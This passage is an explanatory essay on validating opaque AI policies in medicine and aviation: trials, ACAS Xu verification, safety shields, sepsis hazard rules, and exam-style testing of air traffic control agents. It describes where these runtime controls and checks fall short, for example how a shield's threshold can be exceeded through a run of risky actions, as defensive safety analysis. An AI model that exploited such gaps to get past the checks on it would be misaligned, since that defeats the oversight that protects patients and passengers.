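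Some authors add that critics hold machines to a stricter standard than people. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that intensive care doctors often rely partly on intuition when deciding whom to admit, and cannot fully explain those decisions either.

### Rare states, new conditions and responsibility

A drug trial tests one substance at a few doses, but a trial of a dosing policy tests thousands of different recommendations. Suppose a policy raises survival by 1 percentage point for 99.5% of patients and lowers it by 50 points for the rest. Average survival still rises by about 0.7 points, so even a large trial could show an overall benefit despite severe harm to one patient in 200.

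Tests of individual recommendations have a similar limit. If a policy makes no dangerous recommendation in 3,000 independent test cases, its true rate could still be about one in 1,000. At that rate, a hospital that used the policy once an hour for 1,000 patients, for 80 hours each, would receive about 80 dangerous recommendations out of 80,000.

Conditions can also change after the test. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and pairs the arguments with their rebuttals. One rebuttal is that drug trial results usually carry over to new hospitals better than the results of learned models do. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many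 images because of poor lighting.

Another rebuttal is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient influenced the decision, even if nobody knows how the drug works. The doctor can hold back if the patient is much older than the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can make the same comparison with an opaque model, provided the developer discloses whose data trained it. Disclosure helps a doctor recognise an unusual patient, but it won't reveal an unusual combination of readings in a patient who otherwise looks typical. Blackman and Veerapen also note that a wrong answer can come with a sensible-sounding explanation.

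Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings and harder for doctors to work well with it. He favours models that are interpretable by design. How doctors work with a model also matters for validation. A trial has to include them, because testing the policy alone cannot show what happens when they accept some of its doses and change others.

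The last objection concerns responsibility. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedure demands explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources. The citizens' juries preferred the unexplained system for kidney transplants, but their vote doesn't settle what a hospital owes a patient who is refused a kidney. For treatment decisions, Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque tools to clinical guidelines and reject the claim that a doctor who uses an opaque tool can't exercise due care. They think the case against opaque systems is much stronger when the systems act autonomously. Their defence therefore applies more to a sepsis policy that advises a doctor than to an insulin pump that doses by itself.

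### How ACAS X computes its advice

ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft, uses a policy that nobody can read in full. The FAA developed it to succeed TCAS, the system on today's airliners. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, ACAS X tells the pilot how to avoid it, for example by climbing or descending. Its designers assigned each outcome a penalty, very high for a near-collision and low for an unnecessary alert, and had a computer find the advice with the lowest expected penalty, rather than writing the rules themselves.

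The calculation works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest:

1. At that moment, the cost is known, because the aircraft are either too close or not.
2. One second earlier, the computer considers every possible advisory in every combination of heights and climb rates. It works out how likely each next state is and averages their costs.
3. It adds the cost of the advisory itself, stores the total, and marks the cheapest option.
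4. It repeats this for two seconds before, then three, and so on.

In an invented example, the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 1 point for an alert. With 40 seconds left, waiting leads to a near-collision in 0.05% of cases, an average penalty of 0.5 points, which is less than the penalty for an alert. With 20 seconds left, waiting has a 1% risk and an average penalty of 10 points, while an alert reduces the risk to 0.1% and the average total penalty to 2 points. The table's entry for 20 seconds is therefore an alert, although no designer chose that time.

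In flight, the software estimates the state from its sensors, looks up the penalty for each advisory in a table, and issues the advisory with the lowest penalty. Engineers can explain exactly how they produced the table, but it has far too many entries to read, so they tested it on very large numbers of simulated encounters.

ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, can also command turns. An early version of its table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified flight computers. In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues proposed training neural networks to approximate the table. The version that researchers usually study has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time intervals. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn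 left or right. Each has six layers of 50 units and 13,305 parameters. Together, the 45 networks have about 600,000 parameters, which fit into roughly 2.4 megabytes.

Engineers can check the network's advice for any state against the table it compresses, but they have no such reference answers for a sepsis policy.

### What a proof about the network covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a given range. For example, a toy network might take one input, the distance d to another aircraft in thousands of feet. One unit computes max(0, d − 3), and the score for turning exceeds the score for no alert by 4 − max(0, d − 3). Its engineers want to prove that the network always advises a turn when d is at most 5.

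If d is 3 or less, the unit returns zero and the margin is 4. If d is between 3 and 5, the margin is 7 − d, which is at least 2. These two cases cover every distance up to 5, whereas testing a million distances would still leave gaps between them.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units. Each unit can be on or off, so there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check individually. Reluplex, a method Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for an input that breaks the property and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. If no such input exists, the property is proved.

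They proved, for example, that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, within specified ranges of distance, angle and speed. Another network failed a consistency test. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, it should have either continued that advice or ended the alert, but the search found an input for which it did neither. Some other searches ran out of time.

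A proof that two aircraft will miss each other has to cover the whole encounter, not just a single piece of advice, because the advice can change every second. It also needs assumptions about how both aircraft move and how soon they respond. In 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved which advice is safe under stated assumptions of this kind, and found cases in which the advice in an early version of the ACAS X table conflicted with their result.

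The proof also covers only the properties that someone thought to write down. Siu's capture-the-flag experiment showed that people are poor at noticing what a formal rule still allows. For a sepsis policy, engineers might prove that a network never recommends the highest vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure, but they can't prove that its doses improve survival.

The aviation standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in 2018 and one for ACAS Xu in 2020. Both are based on tables, not neural networks. The neural networks in publications on ACAS Xu are research prototypes that have become a common benchmark for verification methods. Proofs about these networks are not an approval to fly, although the publications sometimes give the impression that regulators have approved a neural network.

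### Blocking actions with a shield

Instead of proving that a policy never chooses a dangerous action, engineers can add separate software that blocks such actions. This software is called a shield. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build theirs from a model of the environment and a formal definition of what counts as unsafe. For each action a in each state s, the shield's risk calculation is:

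risk(s, a) = sum over all next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × lowest achievable risk from s′

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. The lowest achievable risk is the probability of an accident if the system takes the safest available action at every later step. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε, which gives four kinds of state:

- In a safe state, the shield allows every action.
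- In a critical state, it blocks some actions.
- In a dangerous state, every action exceeds the threshold, so the shield allows only the least risky one.
- In an unsafe state, the accident has already happened.

The policy can remain opaque because it chooses only among the actions the shield allows. But a shield is usually a large table too, and an operator who sees it block an action may not know why. Rieder and colleagues therefore explain the shield with three kinds of tree. One classifies the current situation, another shows which actions are allowed in it, and a third shows how a blocked action could lead to an accident.

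In their example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second allows only braking because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would reach position 5, where even braking would be too late.

For a simulated three-lane motorway with variable speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries, which a single decision tree reduced to 555 nodes. With the new method, which divides the tree, a user reads one tree of 57 nodes and another with an average of 45. Most of the reduction came from replacing the table with a tree. In the simplest motorway, where the single tree had only 7 nodes, dividing it brought no benefit.

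Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes in a tree and have not yet tested the trees on users. The car example is promising because a driver can compare the distance with 5 metres at a glance. But it explains why the shield blocked an action, not why the policy prefers one allowed action to another.

A shield's guarantee can also be weaker than its threshold suggests. In one simulation, the threshold is 7.5%, but the risk calculated for each action assumes that the system acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the policy instead takes ten actions in a row that each have a 5% risk of an immediate accident, the total risk is about 40%. A threshold of zero avoids this accumulation if the model is right and a safe action exists at the start.

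Researchers lack a model of sepsis patients accurate enough to calculate such risks, but air traffic is easier to simulate. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a rule-based agent that simulates each planned instruction before issuing it. The simulation varies the wind and the pilots' response times, and includes a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If two aircraft come too close in the simulation, Mallard looks for another plan. It also simplifies the problem by keeping aircraft in predefined lanes.

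This check covers only the conditions it simulates, unlike a proof. Kent and colleagues report only preliminary tests in simplified traffic, so Mallard is still a research design.

### Four dangerous decisions in sepsis

Engineers can still write simple safety rules for sepsis treatment without a model of the patient. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They worked with expert clinicians and drew on the medical literature to define four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment, then looked for them at 984,269 decision points in intensive care records.

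| Hazardous decision | Condition of the patient | Decision points with this condition | Share where clinicians made this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Mean blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Highest vasopressor dose | Mean blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean blood pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | 661 | 54% |
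| Highest fluid dose | Mean blood pressure 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure 15 or more | 9,409 | 37% |

The pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

The original AI Clinician learned only from whether patients survived for 90 days. Festor and colleagues retrained it with an added penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

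Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, while the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929. Festor and colleagues emphasise that the last figure is 12% below the clinicians' total, but more than half of that difference existed before they added the penalty, which reduced hazardous recommendations by about 6%, or 1,150 cases. The effect may be small partly because the AI Clinician groups similar patients, so a patient with a pressure of 54 may share a recommendation with one at 58.

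The paper concludes that the change did not harm performance, but the evidence is weak. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians scored about 0. Festor and colleagues point out that a lower score is expected because only the new policy's score includes penalties. One penalty for every three patients would account for the fall without any change in survival, but the figures are also compatible with some loss of survival. And if a survivor earns 100 points, as in the original AI Clinician, a score of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody dies, which is not believable for sepsis.

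A shield could block every decision that fits one of the four descriptions, including the 18,929 that remained under the penalty. But some of these decisions may be right. By the study's definition, clinicians left more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure untreated, and these patients tended to be less ill otherwise. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians knowingly tolerated the low pressure. Some records may also come from patients near the end of life. Conversely, a patient with a certain kind of brain haemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure, so a strict rule could block the correct dose.

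The method therefore works only if experts can express a danger as a rule using values in the record. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that no clear threshold separates safe from unsafe blood pressure, so they repeated their comparison with a range of thresholds. They also list dangers that are harder to define, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

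Rules work best for the errors that doctors already find easiest to catch. The physicians in the London simulation stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but those doses were extreme by design. If a hospital installed a shield that blocked extreme doses, the errors left for its doctors would be subtler, and the doctors could catch a smaller share of them even though fewer dangerous doses reached patients.

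### Examining an agent like a trainee controller

Air traffic controllers must pass practical examinations before they work with real traffic. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, propose the same for AI agents. They adapted a five-month introductory course that NATS gives its trainees under rules set by the British aviation regulator. Agents can practise on about 30 simulated exercises, but the examination exercises stay hidden.

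In the examination, an agent controls traffic for three 30-minute sessions. An instructor watches each session, grades the agent on a four-point scale and writes a report giving reasons for the grade. A certified assessor then considers the reports together and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in safety, controlling technique, planning, and coordination with neighbouring sectors. It must be satisfactory in all four to pass. The researchers left out radio communication and personal qualities such as resilience, which the human examination also covers.

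To check whether instructors agree, the researchers had at least seven of them grade each of 19 recorded sessions, some by agents and some by trainees. The average correlation between instructors' scores was 0.59. Their scores were about as consistent for agents as for trainees, but with a correlation of that size, instructors could still disagree about a borderline candidate.

The researchers tested Hawk and Falcon, the two agents that controllers had watched in the interviews described earlier. They then revised Hawk and tested it again.

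| Examination | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk, first attempt (January 2025) | None | All four |
| Hawk, second attempt (August 2025) | Controlling technique, planning, coordination | Safety |
| Falcon, only attempt (January 2025) | Coordination | Safety, controlling technique, planning |

The safety grades show that an expert can catch faults a numerical test would miss. Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the permitted minimum, so a program that counted breaches of that minimum would have given it a perfect score. The assessor failed it because several of its instructions did not *ensure* separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes or the next instruction never arrives. Hawk also kept aircraft apart, but an assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

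Hawk's improvement is encouraging but hard to interpret. Its developers had read the assessor's comments, and both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises. Some of their changes may therefore have helped Hawk on those exercises without making it better in general. New exercises in each round would reduce that risk.

Ninety minutes of traffic is also too little to reveal rare failures. An examiner can reasonably assume that a trainee who handles three varied exercises well understands the principles behind them, but a neural policy might do equally well and then fail in a slightly different situation. This study doesn't show how well the examination works for neural policies, because neither Hawk nor Falcon is one. Even for people, the course is only the first stage of training.

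### Which errors each method can catch

| Method | Errors it can catch | When | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Faulty inputs and visibly irrelevant reasons | During use, or in an audit | The explanation is faithful, and someone has the time and knowledge to check it |
| Outcome trial | Harm common or severe enough to change average results | Before wide use | Later patients and working conditions resemble those in the trial |
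| Formal verification | Any breach of a stated property within a stated range | Before use, and after each change to the policy | The property is the right one, and the computer runs the network as modelled |
| Runtime limit | Actions that break a rule or exceed a risk threshold | Just before the action | Danger can be defined, the inputs and any model are accurate, and a safer action exists |
| Competence test | Poor technique, even if no accident follows | Before use, and after each change | The exercises are representative, and examiners judge reliably |

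Some errors get past several of these methods at once. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a mean blood pressure of 50 when the true value is 100. A policy that passed a trial and satisfies every verified rule may still raise the vasopressor dose. A shield that receives the same reading will allow the increase, and a rule against undertreatment could block the correct decision to leave the dose alone. An explanation that lists low blood pressure as the main reason could prompt a nurse to check the sensor.

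If the policy ignores a patient's heart failure, a feature ranking will probably omit it too. A runtime rule that checks for the diagnosis before a large dose of fluid can stop the error, but only if someone has recorded the diagnosis.
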